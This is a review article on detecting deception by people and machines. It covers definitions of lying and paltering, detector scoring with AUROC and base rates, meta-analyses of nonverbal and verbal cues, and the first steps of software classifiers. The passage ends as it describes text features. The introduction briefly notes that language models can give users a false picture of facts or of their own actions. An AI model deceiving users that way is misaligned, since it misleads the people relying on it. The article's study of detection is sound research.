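# Detecting deception in humans and AI systems: cue-based and context-based methods

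## What counts as deception, and how detectors are scored

Deception detection is the attempt to determine, from the available evidence, whether someone is trying to create or maintain a belief that they themselves think is false. Police interviewers, border officers, auditors and jurors must do this, and psychologists have been testing how well people do it since before 1980. Engineers have built tools for it, including the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as breathing and sweating during questioning, and software that classifies written statements as truthful or deceptive. More recently, researchers have also tried to detect deception by software, since a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) can give users a false picture of the facts or of its own actions.

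Detectors fall into two broad groups. Cue-based detectors look for signs that accompany lying in the speaker's face, voice or wording, or in a language model's internal workings. Context-based detectors compare the statement with outside information, such as established facts, the speaker's motives and the speaker's earlier statements. Comparing the two groups requires a definition of deception and a scoring method, and the scoring causes more confusion than the definition.

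### Lying and deceiving

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one, which is that a person lies by making a statement to someone else that the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is actually true or the other person doesn't believe it.

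The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to believe, or go on believing, something false that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, this does not require a statement. Kant gives the example of a man who packs his bags as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed, so a trick that fools nobody is only attempted deception.

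Detection concerns attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeed, since an interviewer who sees through a lie has detected something even though she wasn't deceived. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats deception as a deliberate attempt to convince another person of something the deceiver knows to be false. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) refers to agents rather than persons, so software can be the deceiver or the target, and adds that the deceiver must be pursuing some further goal. Establishing what an AI system believes is a separate and hard problem.

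The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes one version of a laboratory game in which a student and a partner answer trivia questions for cash at Michigan State University. The ten questions are very hard, and an experimenter removes money from the pair's pile for each one they miss. Partway through, the experimenter takes a phone call and leaves the room. The answers are in a folder within easy reach. The partner, who secretly works for the laboratory, suggests cheating but drops the idea if the student is unwilling. Afterwards, an interviewer asks the student whether any cheating occurred.

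Suppose the student copied the answers and replies, "No, we didn't cheat." That is a lie, and if the interviewer believes it, it is also a deception. Suppose instead that the partner fetched the folder and the student says, "I never got up from my chair." The sentence is true, but she chose it so that the interviewer would conclude something false. Philosophers call this a palter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she went out with him the night before.

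Suppose instead that the partner peeked while the student was looking the other way, and she says in good faith that nobody touched the folder. Her statement is false, but she has neither lied nor tried to deceive anyone. Error can also run in the opposite direction. If she is convinced that her partner copied an answer, denies it to protect him, and he had in fact merely guessed well, then her denial is true and she has still lied. (Sartre built a short story on this: a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery to mislead them about a comrade's hiding place, and the comrade happens to be there.)

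Checking statements against the facts is not enough to detect deception. Even a perfect fact-checker would flag the student who made an honest mistake and miss the one who never left her chair, whose statement was true but misleading.

Some cases are disputed. Carson imagines a guilty student who denies cheating to a dean, knowing the dean is sure of his guilt but punishes only those who confess. The student does not expect the dean to believe him, so he is not lying on the traditional definition. Carson thinks he plainly is, because he vouches for the truth of what he says. Opinions raise a different difficulty. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) treats people who argue against their own view at an interviewer's request as truthful, because they do not pretend to hold the position they argue for. A liar who has misreported his opinion and then gets the same request ends up arguing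 for his real view while presenting it as an exercise, so he could say the same words as an honest speaker.

### Cues, context and the whole interaction

A *cue* is an observable feature of a speaker or message that should differ between lies and truths in any situation. In the student's denial, a cue might be a pause before the answer, an averted gaze, or an account with few details. An interviewer relying on cues could judge a recording of the answer without knowing what the game was about.

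*Context* is information from outside the message that bears on its truth. Here, it includes the facts that the folder was within reach and that the pair could win money. It would also include a run of correct answers after the experimenter left, if the pair had missed nearly every question before then, and whatever the partner says in his own interview. A contradiction counts as context when the interviewer needs an earlier statement, or someone else's, to notice it.

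An *interaction-level model* also represents the participants' goals, their beliefs and the history of their exchange. In the student's case, this would include what she wants the interviewer to conclude and what she thinks the interviewer already knows. If she believes that her partner has confessed, a flat denial is a bad choice, and she may do better to admit something small. Her best answer depends on her guess about what the interviewer is thinking, so a detector at this level needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants, including its beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

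Sarkadi divides the psychology of deception in much the same way. He objects that cue-based work attends only to surface behaviour and leaves out the knowledge and circumstances behind it, though he is arguing for his own framework. His division is not sharp. He counts interpersonal deception theory, an account of how liars and their targets adjust to one another during a conversation, as a non-cue approach, but concedes that it relies on cues to some extent. A detector can use all three kinds of information at once.

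### Ground truth

Scoring a detector requires *ground truth*, independent knowledge of whether each statement was deceptive. In the cheating game, this comes from the partner, who was in the room and reports to the laboratory. The National Communication Association article adds that, for the material to be realistic, people should decide for themselves whether to lie and should care whether the interviewer believes them. The game meets both conditions. Students choose whether to cheat and then whether to confess (about a third of the cheaters do), and those who deny cheating have reason to fear serious trouble.

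Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports, covering 25 years, on software that classifies verbal statements, and found that only about 12% used material whose truth anyone could fully verify. In 38%, the researchers told people to lie or be truthful and trusted them to comply, although people told to be truthful sometimes invent details, and people told to lie borrow from real memories. Another 26% inferred the labels from proxies, such as court decisions or the impressions of human raters. Using raters' impressions is close to circular, since people are poor at telling lies from truths. Accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher for instructed but unverifiable statements than for verifiable material, and the reviewers suggest that lies and truths may differ more clearly in such experiments than in real life.

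### Two accuracies and a threshold

When the ground truth is known, a detector's accuracy can be measured separately for lies and truths. *Lie accuracy* is the share of lies that it flags rather than misses, and *truth accuracy* is the share of truths that it passes. Flagging a truth is a *false alarm*, so a detector that passes 70% of truths has a false-alarm rate of 30%.

These two accuracies trade off. Most detectors produce a score, such as a suspicion rating or a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which a statement is classified as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. Both accuracies therefore depend on the chosen threshold as well as on how well the detector distinguishes lies from truths.

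To measure a detector's ability independently of any one threshold, researchers plot the share of liars caught against the share of honest people flagged at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

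The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calls AUROC the "accuracy index" and reports a median of 0.86 across laboratory data sets on the polygraph. This does not mean that the polygraph was right 86% of the time. In one of the council's illustrations, a test with an index of 0.80 and a threshold strict enough to catch only half of the liars would flag roughly 12% of honest people. AUROC is a good way to compare two detectors on the same material, but anyone acting on a result needs the error rates at the threshold in use.

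### Truth bias and base rates

Human judges tend to believe statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who had to tell lies from truths with no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Given equal numbers of truths and lies, they would call about 57% of statements true.

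This tendency to judge messages true more often than the evidence warrants is called *truth bias*. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Timothy Levine measures it as the proportion of messages that a judge takes to be honest, and reports that in his own research this proportion is always above one half. Truth bias makes judges more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine calls the *veracity effect*. His truth-default theory also starts from the presumption of honesty, and gives more weight to what people say, taken in context, than to how they behave while saying it.

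Language models that act as judges can show the same truth bias. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were less truth-biased than other models but more so than people. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 judged truths well but lies badly. Newer models have replaced all three, so this result is more useful as a warning about how to score such judges than as a measurement of current ones.

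Once the two accuracies differ, overall accuracy depends on the mixture of statements. The share of statements or speakers in a setting that are deceptive is the *base rate*, and the relation is:

Accuracy = P(truth) × truth accuracy + P(lie) × lie accuracy

P(truth) and P(lie) are the shares of true and deceptive statements. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of truths and 40% of lies. If half of the statements are true, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55. If 90% are true, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67, even though the judge still catches only 40% of lies.

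| Share of statements that are true | Invented judge (70% on truths, 40% on lies) | Average judge in Bond and DePaulo (61% and 47%) | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% | 60% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, where honesty is common, a person who never suspects anybody scores higher than both judges but detects no lies. Software has the same problem. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when 90% of the items in a data set belong to one class, the average classifier reaches 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% it would get by always naming the larger class.

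The formula is true by arithmetic, but the probability model that Hee Sun Park and Levine built on it also assumes that truth accuracy and lie accuracy stay the same when the mix of honest and deceptive messages changes. Judges who sensed that many people were lying to them might grow more suspicious, and overall accuracy would then no longer follow a straight line. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, tested this in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

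Supporters of interpersonal deception theory, such as the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, hold that people do respond to whether a speaker is being honest. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, contrasts this with the Park–Levine view that truth bias makes people insensitive to a speaker's honesty, in live conversation as much as on tape. The three experiments favour Park and Levine on the point they tested, though proponents of the Park–Levine model ran them.

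Whether a judge is biased toward belief also depends on the base rate of lies. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, so a judge who believes 57% of what he hears looks too trusting. Levine argues that outside the laboratory, most people seldom lie and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. If nine statements in ten were true, the invented judge above would believe only 69% of all statements, which would make him too suspicious.

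### From effect sizes to accuracy

Studies of single cues usually report a standardised difference between liars and truth-tellers rather than accuracy. The difference is the gap between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Hedges' *g* is a common version that corrects for small samples. If liars gave 20 details on average and truth-tellers gave 25, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, *g* would be about 0.5.

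When there are equal numbers of lies and truths, Loconte and colleagues convert such a figure into accuracy with the formula Φ(*g*/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below a given value. The formula applies to two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for truths, whose peaks are *g* standard deviations apart. The best threshold is midway between the peaks, *g*/2 standard deviations from each, and it correctly classifies a share Φ(*g*/2) of each group.

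Earlier methods that counted words from fixed dictionaries had a *g* of 0.26, which corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(0.13), or 55.2%. Counts of checkable details had a *g* of 0.49, which corresponds to 59.7%. A cue would need a *g* of about 1.35 to reach 75%. Under the same two normal distributions, AUROC is Φ(*g*/√2), which is 0.57 for a *g* of 0.26 and 0.64 for 0.49. A difference can therefore be statistically significant, and even medium-sized by the standards of psychology, while a detector based on it performs only slightly better than chance.

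The conversion works only if the denominator is the spread among statements or speakers. Bond and DePaulo also express their judges' 54% accuracy as a standardised difference of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That figure divides the judges' average advantage over guessing by the variation in accuracy among judges. Because judges differ rather little, a four-point advantage is enough to produce a difference of 0.40. Using 0.40 as *g* in Φ(*g*/2) would wrongly give an accuracy of 58% instead of 54%.

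### Screening large groups

An officer or investigator usually needs to know how likely a flagged person is to be lying, which cannot be worked out from the detector's accuracy alone. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass a checkpoint, 100 of them lie about the purpose of their journey, and a detector is 75% accurate on both liars and honest travellers. It flags 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 (25%) of the 9,900 honest travellers. Of the 2,550 people flagged, about 3% are lying.

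The National Research Council worked through the same problem for polygraph tests of government staff. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected polygraphs to achieve in the field, and compared two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed the test were guilty, depending on the threshold. In a group of employees that included ten spies, only 0.5% to 5% of those who failed were spies. The council concluded that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per liar caught far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy does. A higher threshold for failing the test puts fewer innocent people under suspicion, but more of the ten spies pass.

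The calculation is easier to apply to a single case using odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the speaker is lying than if they are honest. The checkpoint detector flags 75% of liars and 25% of honest travellers, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial odds of lying, 1 to 99, by 3 gives 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%, as before.

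Context can set the initial odds in this calculation, and it can also supply likelihood ratios. Police, for example, give polygraph tests to people they already suspect on other grounds, which raises the initial odds and makes the same machine look much better. In the cheating game, if one denial in five is a lie, the initial odds of a lie are 1 to 4. A flag from a detector as good as the one at the checkpoint raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Context could then supply a second piece of evidence if a sudden run of correct answers after the experimenter leaves the room were ten times as common among pairs who cheated and lied about it as among honest pairs. If the student's pair had such a run, the odds would become 30 to 4, or 88%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among liars and also among honest students. If the interviewer mentioned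 the lucky run just before asking the question, an honest student might well look rattled, and the detector's flag would then add less than the calculation suggests.

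## How people judge lies from face, voice and words

Many people would take it as a sign of lying if a student looked rattled when asked about cheating, although an honest student may look rattled because she has noticed that the interviewer suspects her. When researchers surveyed beliefs about lying in 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars look away. People also expect liars to fidget, shift in their seats, stumble over words and speak in a higher voice (Hartwig and Bond, 2011, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*). Judging the student by such signs can work only if lying changes behaviour enough for an observer to notice.

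### Why lying might change behaviour

Most explanations of why behaviour should reveal lies share one structure. Levine (2018) calls them cue theories in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*. According to these theories, lying puts a speaker in a different state of mind from telling the truth, and that state changes something observable, such as the voice or the amount of detail in an answer. An observer can then infer the lie from the behaviour, with some risk of error. Cue theories disagree mainly about which state of mind matters.

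The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen put forward the leakage account in 1969. On this account, a liar with a lot to lose feels strong emotions, such as guilt or fear of getting caught, and tries to hide them. Some of the emotion always leaks out, for instance in a micro-expression that crosses the face for a fraction of a second. Ekman's later version adds signs of mental effort. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises the approach as looking for a mismatch between what someone says and what their face and body express. In the cheating game, that might be a flash of fear while the student calmly says that nobody touched the folder.

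Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal widened the account in 1981 to four factors:

- Arousal: the liar's body is on alert, which could raise the pitch of her voice.
- Emotion: she feels fear or guilt, and it may show in her face.
- Mental effort: she has to invent a story and keep it consistent with whatever the interviewer knows, so she may pause more or give fewer details.
- Control: she tries to look honest, and may come across as stiff or rehearsed.

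These factors can work against each other. Arousal should make a liar move more and attempted control should make her move less, so the two effects could cancel out and leave no average difference in hand movements. More fundamentally, an honest suspect can experience all four factors. She may fear that nobody will believe her, strain to remember what happened and try hard to make a good impression. DePaulo later built her 1992 self-presentation account on this similarity. In it, she argued that liars and truth-tellers want much the same thing from their audience, so they should behave in much the same way.

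Cue theorists usually add conditions under which cues should appear. Ekman requires high stakes, and interpersonal deception theory requires a long enough exchange between people who can respond to each other. Levine objects that researchers often use these conditions in circular reasoning. If cues fail to appear, a defender concludes that the stakes were too low, with the missing cues as the only evidence. Researchers can avoid this by assessing the stakes separately from the result. Hartwig and Bond did so in a 2014 synthesis of 125 research reports and found that cues separated lies from truths no better when liars had stronger motives or when speaker and interviewer interacted.

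Leakage has lost favour among deception researchers. In a 2025 survey by Luke and colleagues, they considered it a poor guide to who is lying, according to Markowitz and Levine. They regarded the number of details in a statement as the best-supported cue. These opinions may reflect what researchers have chosen to study as well as what they have found.

### How much liars and truth-tellers differ

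Opinion changed mainly because of a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) that DePaulo and colleagues published in 2003. It covered 158 possible cues from 120 samples of speakers. The cues ranged from blinking and foot movements to general impressions such as how plausible a story sounded. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, report that nearly 75% of the cues had no relation to deception.

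The table below gives some of the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A plus sign means liars show more of the behaviour. The last column converts each difference into accuracy with the same formula as before, Φ(*d*/2).

| Cue | Difference (*d*) | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil dilation | +0.39 | 58% |
| Number of details | −0.30 | 56% |
| Sounding uncertain | +0.30 | 56% |
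| Appearing nervous | +0.27 | 55% |
| Vocal tension | +0.26 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | +0.21 | 54% |
| Speech rate | +0.07 | 51% |
| Eye contact | +0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 0.00 | 50% |

Pupil dilation had the largest effect here, but fewer than ten studies measured it. Eye contact is the cue that people around the world most often mention, but liars and truth-tellers hardly differed on it across the 32 studies that measured it. Liars' stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically structured.

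In Hartwig and Bond's reanalysis of the same data, the average correlation between a cue and deception was about 0.09 across 57 cues, ignoring the direction of the effect. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.18 and an accuracy of 54%. Even this may overstate how well the cues work. If a cue had no effect, chance would still push its measured correlation a little above or below zero, and ignoring the sign means that errors in either direction raise the average.

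### How accurate the judges are

Human judges do about as well as one would expect from these numbers. In Bond and DePaulo's synthesis, their accuracy averaged 54% and varied little across settings, and people whose jobs involve assessing credibility did no better than others.

Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan dispute the idea that nobody is good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes their finding that a minority of psychotherapists quickly recognise lies about feelings, and that some police officers readily recognise lies about crimes. O'Sullivan argues that large differences in skill appear when researchers choose suitable subjects. Studies that average the results of students judging other students could easily miss a small group of experts who are skilled at detecting the kinds of lies they know best.

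Skill at detecting lies is hard to tell from luck. Someone who guesses whether each of ten statements is true will get at least eight right about 5.5% of the time, so a researcher who tests 1,000 guessers should expect around 55 apparent experts. Bond and DePaulo devised a way to estimate how widely scores would vary on an infinitely long test, where luck would average out. They applied it to 142 laboratory studies, in which 19,801 judges assessed 2,945 speakers, and concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. A high score on one short test is therefore poor evidence of talent. Rare specialists may still exist, but someone claiming to be one would have to repeat the performance on new speakers.

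More recent experiments give similar averages. In *The Dimensions of Deception Detection*, Hamlin, Wright and colleagues showed 215 people 26 short videos of students talking about holidays, plans, interests and fears. Each speaker told one lie and one truth. The viewers were right 52.8% of the time, correctly judging 57.7% of truths and 48% of lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data using Levine's truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias and the effects of testing judges with equal numbers of lies and truths.

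Bogaard and her co-authors found no significant difference in how well people detected lies from video, sound alone or a transcript. Each of the 246 participants judged eight accounts of upsetting personal events, half of them invented, in one of these formats. The researchers had expected video to produce the worst results, on the theory that the face misleads people. Some earlier studies had found that seeing the speaker lowered accuracy, while others had found no effect.

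### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People may detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues, in which case teaching them the right ones should help. Or the cues may contain so little information that even an ideal judge would do badly. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to distinguish between these explanations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the model to study judgements based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms.

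Suppose a researcher has 100 recorded denials and has measured the details, pauses and fidgeting in each. She fits a formula that uses these measurements to predict who lied. The correlation between its predictions and the truth measures how much information the cues contain about lying. She then fits a second formula that uses the same measurements to predict whom the judges suspected. The correlation between its predictions and their judgements measures how closely suspicion follows the cues. The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, called the *matching index*, is 1 if the judges combine the cues as the best formula for detecting lies would, and −1 if they do the reverse.

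If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, the judges' accuracy, expressed as a correlation between judgement and truth, is the product of the three numbers. Hartwig and Bond's estimates were:

0.21 (accuracy) = 0.36 (information in the cues) × 0.63 (use of the cues) × 0.93 (matching)

Judges' accuracy is limited mainly by how weakly the cues predict deception. Raising the matching index from 0.93 to a perfect 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Across 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted deception that well, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47 without learning anything new.

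People don't judge lies in the way they say they do. In surveys, they name gaze aversion as the main sign of lying, but when Hartwig and Bond pooled 153 samples of speakers to find which behaviours went with suspicion, eye contact had only a weak correlation with it (−0.15, when the median for all cues was 0.25). Suspicion correlated much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) speakers seemed and how plausible their stories were (−0.47). Plausibility does differ slightly between lies and truths. Where a cue's correlation with suspicion differed significantly from its correlation with actual lying, the correlation with suspicion was always stronger, and judges never treated an established sign of honesty as a sign of deceit.

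Features unrelated to the statement also affect how suspicious people are. For example, people are more likely to believe someone with a baby face. Levine, in *Cues and Cue Theories*, compares single cues to stars and the overall impression, or demeanour, to a constellation. Observers react to the whole display, in which behaviours tend to occur together. He therefore thinks lens-model studies are misleading when they treat correlated cues as separate.

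Hartwig and Bond's figure for matching is less certain than the other two. They could not calculate it within individual studies, so they worked backwards from averages across different sets of studies. They also had to assume that the errors of the two formulas were unrelated. If the errors are correlated at 0.02 to 0.06, as researchers have found in other fields, matching falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. A more direct comparison avoids this problem by using 25 samples in which researchers had measured both actual lying and suspicion. The cues that went with one also tended to go with the other, with a pooled correlation of 0.72.

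The equation probably describes a panel of judges better than a single interviewer. In Bond and DePaulo's synthesis, the average judge's verdicts correlate only about 0.08 with the facts, well below 0.21. Studies of this kind typically average many judges' ratings of each speaker (the median study had 88 judges), which cancels out much of the individual inconsistency. An officer deciding alone may be much less consistent than the 0.63 implies.

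Still, the analysis explains why teaching people about cues achieves so little. Bogaard and her colleagues tested participants on 17 verbal cues, and on average they got only 5.5 right. Those who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but were no better at recognising lies. Hamlin and his colleagues found that relying more on nervous behaviour, or more on detail and involvement, made no difference to accuracy.

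Training studies show the same pattern. Levine reports that training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%, which suggests that it made people more suspicious rather than more skilled. He and his colleagues also ran experiments in 2005 in which one group received sham training. In the most favourable case, people who learned cues taken from the actual test recordings scored 58%, those with sham training scored 56% and those with no training scored 50%. Hamlin and his colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that training does more than a placebo, but the advantage over sham training was only two percentage points and appeared only when the trainers already knew which cues the recordings contained.

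### Methods that score the words

Practitioners who distrust demeanour have developed ways to score what a person says. These methods still rely on cues, but the scorer checks for a list of them, usually in a transcript, instead of forming an overall impression.

*Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA) is based on the idea that accounts of real experiences are richer and less tidy than invented ones. An interviewer asks the speaker to describe what happened in their own words. A trained coder then checks the transcript for 19 criteria, some of which apply mainly to child witnesses. The criteria include the quantity of detail, descriptions of interactions between people, events told out of order and spontaneous corrections. If the student said, "The phone rang on question six, no, seven, because he'd just groaned about the one before," the coder could mark several criteria as present. The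 more criteria a statement meets, the more credible it is supposed to be.

CBCA treats self-corrections and disorderly storytelling as signs of truth, but many people associate both with lying. About 60% of Bogaard's participants thought that liars correct themselves more than honest people do, and half thought that liars tell their stories in a more disorderly way.

*Reality Monitoring* uses eight criteria from research on how people distinguish their own memories from things they have imagined. People experience real events through their senses, so an account of a remembered event should include sights, sounds, and details of where and when things happened. An account of an imagined event should contain more signs of the reasoning that produced it. The coder marks these features in the transcript and compares the totals.

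Both methods have trouble with a liar who was present at the event. The student can describe the room, the questions and the ringing phone from memory and leave out only the moment when she opened the folder, so her account would be rich in genuine detail. It is just as easy to misjudge an honest person as lying if they were bored or have a poor memory, because their account may contain little detail.

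The *verifiability approach* focuses on details that somebody could check. Honest people volunteer such details to clear their names. Liars also want to appear forthcoming, but they prefer details that nobody can check, because a checkable claim could expose them. A coder separates the two kinds of detail in a statement. For example, "I paid by card at the café on the corner just after twelve, and my sister was with me" contains several checkable details, while "I wandered around for a while and felt tired" contains none. The score depends on whether a detail could be checked, so the coder does not need to contact the café. Actually checking the details would be a context-based method rather than a cue-based one.

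Aldert Vrij and colleagues count total details along with *complications*, which are things that make a story more involved than it needed to be. In 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues proposed the simplest method, which is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is. In their experiments, people who followed this rule did better than people who judged freely, who performed at about chance. The rule keeps judges from having to weigh many weak cues and from reacting to irrelevant things such as a baby face. However, it works only if honest and deceptive statements differ in detail. According to Levine's summary of the literature, they differ by between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. That corresponds to an accuracy of 54% to 57%, so higher accuracy depends on material with an unusually large difference in detail.

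Bogaard and colleagues put the average success of verbal tools at around 70% in the better cases. Under the equal-bell-curve formula, 70% requires a difference of about 1.05 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers. No single verbal cue is known to come near that in general. Counts of checkable details reach only about 60% on Loconte and colleagues' figures. A score that combines many criteria could do better than any one of them, but only if the criteria contribute different information and their weights still work on new statements.

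### Levine's objection and the replies

Levine doubts that such weights carry over. He points out that the measured effects of the best-known cues have changed as evidence has accumulated. In Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal's 1981 meta-analysis, the average effect for vocal pitch was 2.26 standard deviations. It was 0.21 in DePaulo's 2003 analysis and 0.18 in a later one by Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39 between 1981 and 2003. The effect for hand movements rose from 0.00, based on 951 people in 29 studies, to 0.38 in Sporer and Schwandt's later, more selective analysis of 308 people in five studies.

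He also found that the cues researchers had studied most often tended to have the smallest effects. An average over three small studies is noisier than an average over 30, so little-studied cues would show more extreme values even if every true effect were equally small. The pattern is a good reason not to trust a large effect from a few studies, but it doesn't mean that a real cue weakens over time.

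Individual studies have much more encouraging results. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 synthesis examined 144 attempts to predict deception from several cues at once. On average, these attempts classified 67.9% of statements correctly, with a correlation of 0.52 between the predictions and the truth. Most of this predictive power came from the strongest cue in each study, which had an average correlation of 0.43, equivalent to a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. Yet when researchers pool the studies that measured any particular cue, its effect is far smaller than 0.95.

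Levine's explanation is overfitting. Suppose a team measures ten cues in 100 interviews and uses a statistical program to choose the weights that best separate lies from truths. The weights will partly reflect chance patterns in those interviews, such as a few liars who happened to speak slowly. A second team does the same with another 100 interviews and finds that different cues work. Both teams can publish a positive result, but each team's formula would probably be much less accurate on the other's interviews.

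Hartwig and Bond's earlier analysis gives some idea of how much overfitting inflates the correlation. They accepted only correlations adjusted downwards for the number of cues, and excluded analyses that selected cues after seeing which ones worked. Their average was 0.36, compared with 0.52 in the later analysis. The two analyses used different sets of studies, so overfitting may not account for the whole difference.

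Cues from earlier research failed to carry over in the first of the sham-training experiments. Levine and his colleagues taught one group four cues that earlier studies had linked to lying, and this group did worse than people with no training. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of the four cues differed significantly between lies and truths, but in the opposite direction from earlier findings. The cues differed by at most 0.35 standard deviations between lies and truths, but by up to 2.72 between the two speakers in the recordings. With only two speakers, the reversal could easily be a quirk of those individuals. That supports Levine's argument, since an interviewer usually faces one individual at a time.

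In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke used simulations to show that small studies and the selective publication of positive results could have greatly inflated many reported effects. In a study of 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2 and only significant results are published, every published estimate in the right direction will be more than three times the true difference, and pooling those estimates won't remove the error.

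Researchers who defend verbal cues accept much of this criticism for demeanour but argue that words are different. Bogaard and her co-authors say that verbal cues have moderate effects and nonverbal cues weak ones, and that people who are better at detecting lies rely more on content. Similarly, in a study of police officers by Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull, the more successful officers said they paid more attention to what suspects said, and those who relied more on nonverbal cues were less accurate. Training in verbal content also works better than training in nonverbal behaviour. Levine himself accepts that the effect of detail is real and calls it probably the best documented of all.

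There is a fairly strong case that words are better cues to lying than demeanour, but a weaker one that findings about verbal cues will replicate. Bogaard and her colleagues count a cue as diagnostic if it differed significantly in the expected direction in more than 65% of studies, or if its effect was large enough (for example, half a standard deviation). Selective publication inflates both measures. When Markowitz and Levine recently gave language models the main writings on seven deception theories, including the verifiability approach, the models' accuracy stayed at about 54.5%. The models were reading short texts, however, and trained human coders may do better. The most convincing test would be to fix a scoring rule and its threshold in advance, then have another laboratory apply them to new speakers.

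A cue that passes such a test may still be weak evidence about one person. Levine asks how few details a statement must contain before it should be called a lie, given that detail also depends on memory, attention and how long ago the event happened. The likelihood ratio partly answers this. If honest and deceptive accounts truly differ in average detail by 0.3 standard deviations, a statement one standard deviation below the midpoint between them is only about 1.35 times as probable from a liar as from an honest speaker. If one denial in five in the cheating game is a lie, such a statement from the student should raise the interviewer's estimate that she is lying from 20% to about 25%.

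## Software that classifies human statements

An interviewer learns little from a single cue, such as a lack of detail. Software can measure hundreds of features of a statement, apply the same rules every time, and combine the results using weights estimated from data. Researchers have been building such classifiers for 25 years, and on average the classifiers do clearly better than unaided people. It is hard to say how much better, because a program can score well on some of the most popular data sets without detecting lies.

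### From statements to numbers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used a public collection of about 5,000 short stories. Some writers described a memorable event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Other writers received these summaries and made up stories about the same events. Because the real and invented stories share their topics, a classifier can't tell them apart by topic alone. The labels are not fully certain, however, because nobody could check whether the remembered stories were accurate.

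The next step is to turn each story into a list of numbers. The oldest approach uses a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as pronouns, negations and emotions. The best-known program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Suppose the student in the cheating game says, "No, we didn't cheat. I never got up from my chair." Three of the eleven words are first-person pronouns (*we*, *I*, *my*) and three are negations (*no*, *didn't*, *never*), so each category scores 27%.

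Word counts keep more of the text. The classifier receives one number for each word or short phrase it tracks, and most of these numbers are zero for any given statement. The counts preserve word order only within the short phrases. Kleinberg and his colleagues removed very common words, reduced the others to their stems and dropped rare or uninformative items, which left 321 words and phrases.

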